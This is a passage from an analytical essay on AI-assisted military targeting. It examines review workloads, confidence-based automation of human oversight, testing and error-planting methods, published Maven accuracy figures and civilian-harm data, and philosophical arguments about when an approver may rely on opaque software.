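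Verified records go out of date, so the second method is to put an expiry date on the intelligence. The work is modest if a command spreads it over the year. With 3,000 fixed targets, a one-year limit means renewing about eight a day, which takes one reviewer roughly six hours at 45 minutes each. A three-month limit means 33 a day and three reviewers. New imagery would add to the cost. An expiry date works only if the target leaves the strike list when the date passes, because a commander in a hurry can dismiss a warning.

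A third option is to examine nominations more closely when a mistake could do more harm. Suppose the 20 reviewers spend four hours on each of the 30 nominations that seem most dangerous that day. They have 80 hours left for the other 970, or about five minutes each. This is much better than spending 12 minutes on each nomination if they choose the right 30. But they have to choose before they have checked, and a school that the database lists as a naval building may seem to carry little risk.

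Reviewers can reduce that problem by sorting nominations on facts that don't depend on the label, such as the distance to the nearest homes, the age of the last observation, and whether all the evidence has a single origin. They could also spend four hours on each of ten nominations picked at random from the other 970. That would leave only two and a half minutes for each of the remaining 960, but the sample might reveal errors that the sorting rule keeps missing.

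The simplest method is to accept only as many nominations as reviewers can check. With 20 reviewers and four hours per check, the limit is 50 a day. This is the only one of the four methods that guarantees every target a full check, but commanders have the most reason to resist it. A limit on all nominations would delay a strike on artillery firing at a town as well as a strike on an empty depot, so a workable version would need exceptions. If staff could claim an exception for any target by calling it urgent, the limit would soon have little effect.

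### Letting the model's confidence decide

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, writing at the US Army War College, propose automating the choice of what people check. They address the queue that forms when software finds thousands of possible targets in satellite images within seconds and analysts have to inspect each one. A small program, called a controller, would set the amount of human involvement separately for each target.

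The controller uses two main inputs, the model's confidence in its detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with something like a volume knob. It rates each as low, moderate or high, but the categories overlap, so a confidence of 80% might count as 85% "high" and 15% "moderate". Nine rules then assign a level of oversight to each combination. Human involvement is greatest when confidence and risk tolerance are both low, and least when both are high.

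The controller averages the rules that apply to get a number between 0 and 1. Above 0.75, a person verifies the software's output at every stage. Below 0.25, the software completes every stage except the last, in which an officer always decides whether to approve the strike. Between those values, a person steps in only if the model's confidence or the estimated risk of unintended harm fails a strict threshold.

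This would let analysts spend their time on doubtful cases instead of confirming obvious tanks in open country, but it works only if the confidence figure is reliable. K.'s score of 93% would count as high, but it came from counting one phone call three times. The correct figure was 36%, which would fall between low and moderate and probably send the nomination to a person. The inflated score would therefore let the nomination skip the check that might have found the error.

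Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Lowrance and colleagues' design uses a function that makes the scores for all the known categories add up to 100%. If a network is trained to recognize only tanks, trucks and launchers, it divides the 100% among them even when the picture shows a tractor. Developers can add a "none of these" category, but the network may still put an unfamiliar object in the wrong category.

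Suppose the software makes 1,000 detections and rates 800 of them as high confidence, so those 800 skip the intermediate checks. If 95% of those are correct, 40 are errors. If the enemy then camouflages its vehicles and accuracy falls to 80% while the confidence scores stay the same, 160 are errors. The analysts still receive 200 doubtful cases, so they can't tell from their workload that anything has changed.

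Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on images unlike their training data, such as winter images when the training images came from summer. They also want analysts to search some of the raw imagery without hints from the software, because nothing else would reveal the targets the software missed. They had not tested the controller and listed experiments as future work.

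The final human decision is meant to be a failsafe, but if 800 targets reach one officer in a ten-hour shift, the officer has 45 seconds for each. One proposal is to share these decisions among several officers, which would help, though each officer would still see information that only the software had handled. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the analyst and the commander must understand how a model produced both the target and the stated certainty, which an officer can't do in 45 seconds.

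Commanders are likely to set the knob to accept more risk when fighting is heaviest, which is also when smoke, damaged buildings and fleeing civilians may make the images least like those the model was trained on. A safer design would add checks when the model's confidence is low and keep the usual checks when it is high, but this would lose much of the speed the proposal is meant to gain.

### Who sets the tempo

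How much reviewers can check depends partly on why the military is in a hurry, and in one view the enemy sets the pace. Lowrance and colleagues expect a war against a comparable army to involve thousands of targets a day, many of them weapons that will fire on friendly troops unless those troops fire first. According to Tollast and colleagues, one Russian army formation has 170 drone crews, and its headquarters alone would add at least 40 to 45 potential targets at full strength. Many of these move and hide. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a NATO-affiliated air power centre, warns that the alliance lacks the capacity to attack hundreds of targets a day, and calls for commanders to delegate authority in advance. In such a war, soldiers and civilians may die if a reviewer delays a strike to wait for a photograph.

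Some practitioners go further, telling Tollast and colleagues that legal and ethical safeguards that slow British operations are an unacceptable risk because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by the rules. This argument is weaker because an enemy's violations don't end or reduce the legal duty to verify a target, although danger can limit how much checking is feasible.

In the other view, commanders and governments often create the urgency themselves, as the American administration did when it demanded an overwhelming first assault on Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give an example from the 2003 Iraq war. General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated that after he raised the priority of a few dozen existing targets, the air planning cycle made him wait three or four days to hit them.

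Commanders can have good reasons for wanting speed even when their government chooses the day a war begins. A surprise attack may destroy missiles before the enemy can launch them, and a fixed headquarters is worth less as a target once its staff have left. These are reasons to attack many targets together, but they don't prevent staff from checking the targets first. The government can usually delay the attack until the checks are finished, unless the threat it wants to remove is about to materialise.

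Britain is trying to avoid the conflict between speed and checking. One principle of its Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces, is that assurance, legal, ethical and security work "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards inherently slow a process down because they add steps. Software at Strategic Command apparently made reviews both shorter and more frequent, which suggests their argument needs some qualification, although even a 45-minute review still adds time.

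Both views can be right, depending on the target, so an approver needs to ask what would happen if this strike waited. A launcher preparing to fire may leave only minutes for a check, while a strike on a building that has stood for ten years can usually wait for a new photograph. K. may leave the house within the hour, which limits the time for finding out who is inside with him. But the claim that he is a commander dates from a call on 3 March, and the software calculated his score on 10 May, so reviewers had more than nine weeks to check his role.

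## Testing the system and the people who review it

Nine weeks was plenty of time to discover that K.'s three reports came from one call, but reviewers might still have been unsure whether he was a commander. Some claims stay uncertain however long people work on them. But a command can measure how often its software gets such claims wrong, and how often its reviewers notice, by testing both on cases with known answers.

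The results wouldn't settle K.'s case, but they would help an approver interpret the screen. Of every 100 men whom the software scores at 93%, about 93 should turn out to be commanders. If only 60 do, the approver has good reason to treat the next 93% as roughly 60%. (Whether a good record justifies believing a single result is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

### Knowing the right answer

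A test needs ground truth, a record of the facts established independently of the software. Testers can get this fairly easily for vehicles. They park tanks, trucks and decoys on a training range, write down where each one stands, and fly a drone overhead. To test how well the software identifies a man's role in an armed group, they have to find old cases that somebody later resolved, perhaps because troops captured the man and his papers. Such cases may be unrepresentative, because troops capture people only in places they can reach, and the software may do better there because more aircraft and informants cover the area.

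A test that uses analysts' existing labels as the right answers measures only how often the software agrees with the analysts. If testers had taken their answers from MIDB, the database that listed the Minab school as a military site, they would have marked software correct for calling the school a naval building and wrong for recognising it as a school.

### Misses and false alarms

A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. For example, a test might include 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers and the rest are ordinary trucks.

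| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Trucks wrongly flagged as launchers | 0 of 980 | 40 of 980 |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 96% |

Program A never flags anything, yet it has the higher accuracy because nearly all the vehicles are trucks. Program B finds 90% of the launchers, but 40 of its 58 flags are wrong, so an officer who struck everything it flagged would hit more than twice as many trucks as launchers. Testers therefore need to report the miss rate (10% for Program B) and the false-alarm rate (4%) separately, along with the number of objects of each kind in the test.

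The two errors also endanger different people. A launcher that the software misses may fire on friendly troops, while the driver of a truck that it wrongly flags as a launcher may be killed. With software that detects civilians, misses endanger the civilians, so a command might sensibly accept many false alarms to avoid misses.

### Testing in realistic conditions

Test results also depend on where and when the testers collect their images. Suppose a program identifies 95% of vehicles correctly in clear air and 40% in smoke. If nine-tenths of the test images are clear, the program scores about 90%. In a battle where half the images contain smoke, the same program gets about 68% right.

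The Pentagon has long rated new technology on a scale from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has worked in real operations. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that this scale suits hardware better than AI. An AI prototype can reach level 7 by working in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey want testers to measure false positives and false negatives across many scenarios, including deliberate attempts to break the system, and to test it with the people who will use it. They acknowledge that this may take thousands of simulated missions, which costs money and delays deployment.

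Some conditions are hard to reproduce in a test because the enemy chooses them. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets on his front because they are all camouflaged. A test on parked, uncovered vehicles would not reveal this problem.

### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The public figures for Maven's image recognition are few and fairly old. Military Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept, gives earlier figures from a book by journalist Katrina Manson. The last row of the table covers a different system, an experimental US Air Force targeting program.

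| System | Reported accuracy | Conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Maven models | Below 30%, at times below 10% | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Models in use from 2017; book published in 2026 |
| Maven | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Overall | Published in 2024 |
| Maven | Below 30% | Bad weather, poor visibility and the like | Published in 2024 |
| Air Force experiment | About 25% | Real conditions | 2021 |

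The Air Force program's confidence rating was 90%, but it was right about a quarter of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An approver who saw only the confidence rating could not have known how often the program was wrong.

None of these figures separates misses from false alarms or comes with the number of images it is based on. The models in use now may be much better, since developers have had more than two years to improve them. But in its reply to Airwars and The Intercept, as Bot Mutiny reports it, Palantir praises Maven's "superior technology" without giving an accuracy rate.

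A program that scores below an analyst can still help. If the scores of 60% and 84% are the shares of objects that the program and the analyst find, and their misses are independent, together they would find about 94%. If the program finds only objects the analyst would have found anyway, it adds nothing. Either way, the analyst also has to deal with the program's false alarms.

The figures also concern objects in images, so they don't measure whether other information about a target is correct. Software that recognises every truck could still be wrong about K.'s rank, and the Minab building was exactly where the database placed it.

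### How many cases a test needs

Software that makes no errors in 300 test cases could still have an error rate above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make such a run even less likely. The result therefore supports an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When a test finds no errors, testers can approximate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of cases.

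| Cases tested with no errors | Highest error rate that fits, at 95% confidence | Possible errors in 1,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Even if a test on 300 cases had found no errors, about ten of the 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran could still have been wrong.

The calculation is valid only if testers choose the cases at random and the errors are independent. Three hundred frames from one drone flight might provide little more evidence than a single case. If developers fix the software after a failure, they need 300 new cases to test it again, because they have adjusted it to the old ones. A command could collect that many cases of parked vehicles in a few days, but it might never have 300 cases of men whose roles it knows for certain.

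### Sampling what the software threw away

People check only the items that software flags, so they tend to discover its false alarms but not its misses. Lawyers face the same problem when they use software to pick out the relevant emails from a million in a court case. They read a random sample of the emails it rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

Targeting staff could do this with imagery. Suppose a program searches 100,000 drone images for people and flags 1,000, of which 800 show people. Testers then examine a random sample of 1,500 of the 99,000 images it discarded and find people in three, or 0.2%. At that rate, about 198 of the discarded images show people. The program therefore missed about 198 of the 998 images that show people, or one in five, even though it was wrong about very few of the images it discarded.

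Three images support only a rough estimate. The 95% range runs from about 40 missed images to about 580, so the program may have found anywhere from 58% to 95% of the images with people in them. Testers can narrow the range by examining more images and by taking extra samples from night flights or crowded districts, where they expect more misses. They should also mix in some flagged images and hide which are which, since a person who believes an image is empty may only glance at it.

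Like the estimate from two teams' overlapping lists, the method can't detect people whom the images don't show, such as a family under a roof. It also requires staff to keep the images the software discarded, because nobody can estimate the misses once they are gone.

### Why strikes give poor feedback

Militaries can't easily test targeting software against the results of past strikes, because those results are often disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from American actions there since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while US forces had confirmed five. Targeting software would look much more accurate if testers used the military's count than if they used Airwars'.

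Investigators may also be unable to reach a conclusion. American aircraft struck the area around Jamaame in southern Somalia on 14 and 15 November 2025, and residents reported 10 to 12 civilian deaths. US Africa Command's assessment did not find it more likely than not that its strikes were responsible, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. The command didn't say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths there over the following days, but there was also ground fighting, and the network's data don't show who caused each death. Testers who record such a case as "no civilians harmed" score the software as correct without proof that it was. Africa Command has reversed earlier findings that its operations had harmed nobody.

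Outsiders now get even less information. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) notes that the command no longer gives full details after strikes and that some announcements contain no casualty assessment.

Rejected nominations rarely produce feedback. If an approver turns down the strike on K., nobody may ever learn whether K. was a commander. The military then has outcomes only for nominations that looked convincing enough to approve. It could partly correct this by investigating a random sample of the rejected ones.

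### Maven in Syria and Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars and The Intercept jointly published in November, is the best public attempt to connect Maven with results on the ground. It examines the software's early years, beginning with a strike in Syria.

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had finished work at an olive press and were driving home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

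This detection would have counted as a success on a test range, because there was a vehicle and Maven found it. If Barakat is right, the mistake was about who was inside, which a test of vehicle detection doesn't measure, however many vehicles it includes.

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the other figures.

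| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so reflect the higher toll per strike. Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since its purposes include finding more targets faster.

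The higher toll per strike is weaker evidence than it seems. If 1 in 7 means 9 of 64 strikes, and more than 1 in 5 means 31 of 153, a difference that large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed.

American policy changed, however, in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Before that, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab had previously been targets only if officials judged them a threat to the United States. The new directive let the military kill anyone it considered a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the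 military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without Maven.

The policy explanation has wider support. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 air operations in four countries and linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes. That investigation also used Airwars' data, so it is not an independent count.

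The most serious obstacle is that outsiders don't know which of the 153 strikes involved Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. In one exception, after American strikes in Iraq, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from those strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Even in that case, the public record does not show whether the software made a mistake.

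Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia. That is a fair reading of the figures, and it counts against claims by officials and companies that Maven protects civilians. But the figures also can't show that Maven increased harm. Comparing strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and in the same months, would be much more informative, if the military kept the records needed to do it.

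### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Tests of the software leave out the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes. In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions concern about the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions and lists five witnesses, including specialists from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI.

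Part of that warning can be measured, and airports do something similar with baggage screeners. During an ordinary shift, software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The software records whether the screener raises the alarm, and either way it then reveals that the threat was artificial.

A command could test reviewers by adding nominations with known errors to their queue. One might rest on three reports that all repeat a single call, and another might label a clinic as a depot. Testers would also have to prepare the underlying reports and images, or a reviewer who opened the sources would find nothing. Above all, they must ensure that a planted nomination cannot lead to a strike, for example by inventing the location and having software block the nomination after the approver's decision.

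Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. Suppose also that 100 of every 1,000 real nominations are wrong. If the reviewers catch errors at the same rate and reject no correct nominations, they reject 30 and approve 970, of which 70 are wrong. The review reduces the share of wrong nominations from 10% to about 7%.

| Share of wrong nominations caught | Wrong ones among those approved |
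|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 60% | 4% |
| 91% | 1% |

The testers also need to include correct nominations, because a reviewer who rejects 30% of nominations at random will catch about 30% of the planted errors. If 100 of the 1,000 real nominations were wrong, that reviewer would stop about 30 of them along with 270 correct ones, and 10% of the remaining 700 would still be wrong.

An average can also conceal what reviewers never catch. Imagine that the 40 errors were of four kinds, with ten of each.

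| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Map pin in the wrong town | 8 of 10 |
| Observation a year out of date | 4 of 10 |
| One call counted as three sources | 0 of 10 |
| Phone in somebody else's hands | 0 of 10 |

The reviewers would still have caught 30% overall, but their approval would be worth very little in a case like K.'s. The screen may be at fault rather than the reviewers. To find out, the command could show the same errors to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, giving one the usual summary and the other the full sources. If the second group catches many more, better access to the sources would help. If neither group catches them, reviewers may need more time for each review or different training.

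Planted errors can also test what staff believe about the software. Before the war with Iran, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Someone could have tested this by entering 20 records with old dates and checking for warnings. The same test would give an error rate for the functions Palantir added after the Minab strike.

Reviewers who know a test is under way will look harder, so the planted errors need to be rare and unannounced. With 1,000 nominations a day, 40 planted errors a month would be one in 750. Testers can also plant only the errors they think of, and these may be easier to spot than the software's own mistakes, which look plausible because the software scored them highly. Reusing real past errors would help, with names and places altered so that reviewers don't recognise them.

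### Rejection rates and time on screen

Commands can collect other figures without planting anything. The easiest is the share of nominations that reviewers reject, but it depends on the nominations as well as the reviewers. Suppose 10% of one command's nominations are wrong and its reviewers catch 30% of those. They reject 3% of all nominations, and about 7% of the ones they approve are wrong. At a second command, only 3% of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch them all, so they also reject 3% but approve no wrong ones. The rejection rate becomes even less useful if commanders set a goal for it, because reviewers can meet the goal by rejecting nominations for missing paperwork.

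A very short time on screen can show that no real check took place, since nobody can open three reports and compare their origins in 20 seconds. A long time proves much less, because the reviewer may have been on the phone or rereading the same summary. A log of which reports the reviewer opened is better evidence, though it doesn't prove that the reviewer understood them.

These figures are still useful for spotting changes. If the rejection rate falls from 8% to 1% in a week when nominations double, a commander should ask why. Planted errors from that week could show whether the nominations had improved or the reviewers had stopped checking them.

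### Repeating the tests

A good test result from last year may no longer hold, because developers retrain models, enemies change their camouflage and experienced reviewers leave. Browne and Bailey therefore want monitoring to continue after a system enters service, with a way for operators to report problems.

How much of this happens is uncertain. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets, and published the results in October 2026. Officials from three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage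 such monitoring, but the division that helps teach them to staff had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the others.

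## When an approver may rely on what cannot be checked

Even if a command has done all this testing and found that its software's scores are accurate, the approver still can't repeat the calculation for K. or listen to the intercepted call. Relying on the score anyway is epistemic dependence, which means believing something on the authority of a source whose reasons one cannot assess. Most philosophers who have examined it had doctors, physicists and courts in mind, but their arguments also apply to an approver.

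### Trusting people who have the evidence

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is often rational to rely on experts. A layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. They need evidence that the expert is competent, but don't need to understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig's main example is a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. If such results count as knowledge, then either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or only the group knows them.

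Hardwig adds that laypeople who insist on making up their own minds end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. An approver who overrules an imagery analyst after glancing at a photograph will probably do worse than one who defers.

But a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. In K.'s case, that is the analyst who listened to the call, who reported only that K. "may be" a commander, a weaker claim than the one on the screen. And if nobody established that the speaker was K., trusting the people who passed the claim along can't make up for that.

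Trust in one expert also doesn't count as evidence against another. The approver can't dismiss the informant who said K. was a driver by pointing out that the analysts are competent, because somebody has to weigh the call against what the informant saw. When experts disagree and a layperson can't rank them, Hardwig advises suspending belief if possible. An approver can do that by delaying or refusing the strike, although either may have harmful consequences.

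### Five tests for choosing whom to trust

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objects that Hardwig's account leaves laypeople trusting experts blindly. He identifies five kinds of evidence that would help a novice choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert.

| Evidence | What an approver could look at |
|---|---|
| Arguments | How the analyst answers the informant's report |
| Agreement | Whether other analysts reached the conclusion by their own route |
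| Appraisals by other experts | Certificates, or the opinion of a reviewer with full access |
| Interests | Who gains if the approver accepts the nomination |
| Track record | How often the source's earlier claims of this kind were right |

A novice usually can't judge an argument's technical steps, but can observe how each side handles objections. An expert who rebuts every objection probably knows more than one who rebuts none. An approver could ask the analyst, for example, whether K. might have borrowed the phone. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching. The warning applies even more to a language model, which can produce a fluent answer with or without relevant evidence.

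Goldman's treatment of agreement is the most useful part for a fused nomination. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and shows with Bayes' rule that their agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a reviewer who endorses 80% of an analyst's right conclusions and 80% of the wrong ones. Suppose another reviewer endorses 90% of the right conclusions and 30% of the wrong ones. That reviewer's agreement is three times as likely if K. is a commander as if K. is not, so it raises the probability that K. is a commander from 36% to about 63%, even if the reviewer and the analyst worked from the same call.

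The approver may not know which kind of reviewer has signed. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent unless they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that experts in one field are often influenced by the same third person. His reply applies more strongly to targeting, where analysts share databases and read each other's reports. An approver should therefore assume that the analysts' judgments are not independent until someone shows otherwise.

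Appraisals by other experts have a similar weakness. A certificate shows that an analyst has learned methods senior analysts accept, so it won't reveal an error the whole profession shares.

Goldman illustrates the test of interests with research on cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. An approver could ask whether K.'s informant has a grudge, or whether the unit's superiors judge it by the number of targets it produces. Often nobody knows the answer. Guerrero points out in *Living with Ignorance* that lacking a reason to trust an expert's sincerity is different from having a reason to distrust it.

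Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. A novice can't predict a solar eclipse but can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. In targeting, troops who search a house can find out whether a phone was there, but they may never learn whether its owner was a commander. A source can therefore have an excellent record of locating phones but no record of judging rank.

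Some philosophers doubt this approach. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem Goldman set out to solve. An approver can't give it up so easily, because refusing a strike is also a decision. But the tests are better for finding reasons to distrust a source than for proving it right.

### When no person holds the reasons

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, explains why a chain that runs through a computer, unlike Hardwig's, may not end with a person. He calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know every step that matters to whether its result is justified, and *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all.

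K.'s score is opaque to the approver only in the weaker sense, because an analyst with the reports and the likelihood ratios could redo the multiplication in a minute. A large neural network that finds K.'s face in 10,000 hours of video is probably essentially opaque to everybody. Humphreys distinguishes such opacity from ordinary division of labour. In the physics experiment, different people understood different parts, but no group can in practice reproduce most large simulations.

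In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) considers Humphreys's definition of opacity too narrow. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in machine learning doesn't come from the limitations of the people using it. If he is right, better training for approvers would not remove that opacity.

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can justifiably believe a simulation's result, even if nobody can follow how it was produced, as long as the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives true results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. They find evidence of reliability in checks of the code and its output, in whether different models give similar results, in the history of successes and failures, and in expert knowledge.

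Most people rely on a thermometer without understanding how it works, and this approach suits some military software well. If a program has found 95% of parked tanks in varied and realistic tests, an officer can reasonably rely on it to find parked tanks without understanding the network. For a nomination like K.'s, the approver needs to know which cases the program is reliable for, who showed that it is, and whether it stays reliable when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

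The first of these matters because every case belongs to many classes. Suppose a command tests its software on 1,000 old cases with scores of about 93%.

| Class of case | Cases | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases scored at about 93% | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |
| Evidence with two or more separate origins | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Evidence with a single origin | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| Single origin, and only the phone identifies the speaker | 20 | 6 | 30% |

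The software's scores match its overall record exactly, but K. belongs in the last row. The approver should use the narrowest class that has enough cases, but with only 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Sorting cases into these rows requires a record of where the evidence came from.

Who ran the test also matters. An approver who can't repeat the test depends on the testers as much as on the software, so Goldman's questions about interests and track record apply to the testers. A vendor's unpublished figure deserves less trust than a result from testers who lose nothing if the product fails.

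Deception is harder to deal with because reliability depends on the surroundings as well as the program. A thermometer works partly because nobody is trying to fool it. K. may learn that drones follow phones and give his to a cousin. The software would process the signal exactly as it did in the test, but the signal would no longer lead to K. Testers can simulate the tricks they know about, so a good result is a reason to rely on the software against those tricks but little evidence of how it would handle new ones.

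### Why a high probability may not be enough

Even a correct figure of 93% may not justify a strike. In a well-known puzzle that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described in 1977, a thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of a ticket. The probability that the spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally needs only to find a claim more likely than not. Yet most people think the spectator should win. In a criminal version, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict one of them on that figure alone.

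Suppose captured records show that a camp houses 93 fighters and seven hired cooks. A drone follows one man as he leaves, and he is 93% likely to be a fighter. Suppose instead that a witness who knows the man says he is a fighter, and that such witnesses are right 93% of the time. Many people would be more willing to rely on the witness than on the records, although the probability is the same.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered one explanation in 2012. They argued that good evidence is sensitive to the truth, meaning it would probably have been different if the claim were false. If the man were a cook, the witness would probably have said so, but the camp's records would have been the same. K.'s nomination partly fails this test because two of its three reports are copies.

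The main reply is that all intelligence is probabilistic, including the witness's testimony. If an approver acted on 100 witnesses of this kind, seven of the men killed would not be fighters, the same number as with the records. If the witnesses were right only 85% of the time, relying on them instead would kill 15 men who were not fighters. This is a strong objection to assuming that personal testimony is better. But someone can ask a witness how he or she knows the man, while the camp's records offer no way to tell the cooks from the fighters. The puzzle is therefore a good reason to look for evidence about the individual when there is time, but a weaker reason to refuse approval when there is not.

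Courts also differ from commanders. If a court wrongly rejects the organiser's claim, he loses the price of a ticket, whereas a fighter whom a commander leaves alone may kill someone. However, a defendant can answer the evidence and appeal, while the man leaving the camp can't.

Another reply is that commanders have always relied on other people's judgement. Hardwig's argument supports this, and a rule against such reliance would stop nearly every military operation. But a commander could usually send for the officer who wrote a report and question him. Analysts also tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a fault in one model can affect every nomination it handles.

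### How the stakes change the standard

Many philosophers hold that people need stronger justification when a mistake would be worse. A simple calculation shows why. Let W be the harm of killing the wrong man, L the harm of leaving a real commander alone, and p the probability that the man is a commander. A strike reduces the expected harm only if

(1 − p) × W < p × L

which means that p must be greater than W / (W + L).

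| Harm of killing the wrong man, compared with leaving a commander alone | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 90% |
| 19 times as bad | 95% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |

The formula leaves out the family who may be in the house, whose deaths would count against the strike even if K. were certainly a commander. The formula also depends on what would happen if the strike were delayed. If K. will still be within reach tomorrow, L is only the harm he might do in a day, plus some allowance for losing track of him. A smaller L raises the standard, so an approver needs more certainty when waiting would risk little harm.

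Jason Stanley argued in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that the stakes can affect whether a person knows something. Critics answer that the stakes affect only whether it is sensible to act on a belief. On either view, the approver needs more evidence when the stakes are higher.

A higher threshold doesn't help if the software calculated the score wrongly. A threshold of 95% would stop K.'s nomination today, but one more copy of the same call in the system would raise his score to about 99%, and the nomination would pass.

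### Trained judgement and familiarity

Two papers from 2026 argue that whether relying on an opaque military system is justified depends on the people who use it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that by default commanders should not use such systems. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and a heavy workload use up. In their view, a commander should consider an opaque system only if she expects to run out of judgement before she has made the critical decisions, and if neither simpler software nor other officers can relieve her. She also needs a minimal understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it might make. The less she understands, the tighter the limits she should set on where and when it operates.

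One proposed way to check such decisions afterwards is to look at how much capacity for judgement the commander has left at the end of the day. If she delegated tasks to an opaque system and has more than a little left, she is taken to have delegated too much. This rule is doubtful because it leaves no reserve for a surprise and means that a nearly exhausted person handles the day's last nominations. A commander who sensibly held back some capacity for a second attack that never came would also fail the test.

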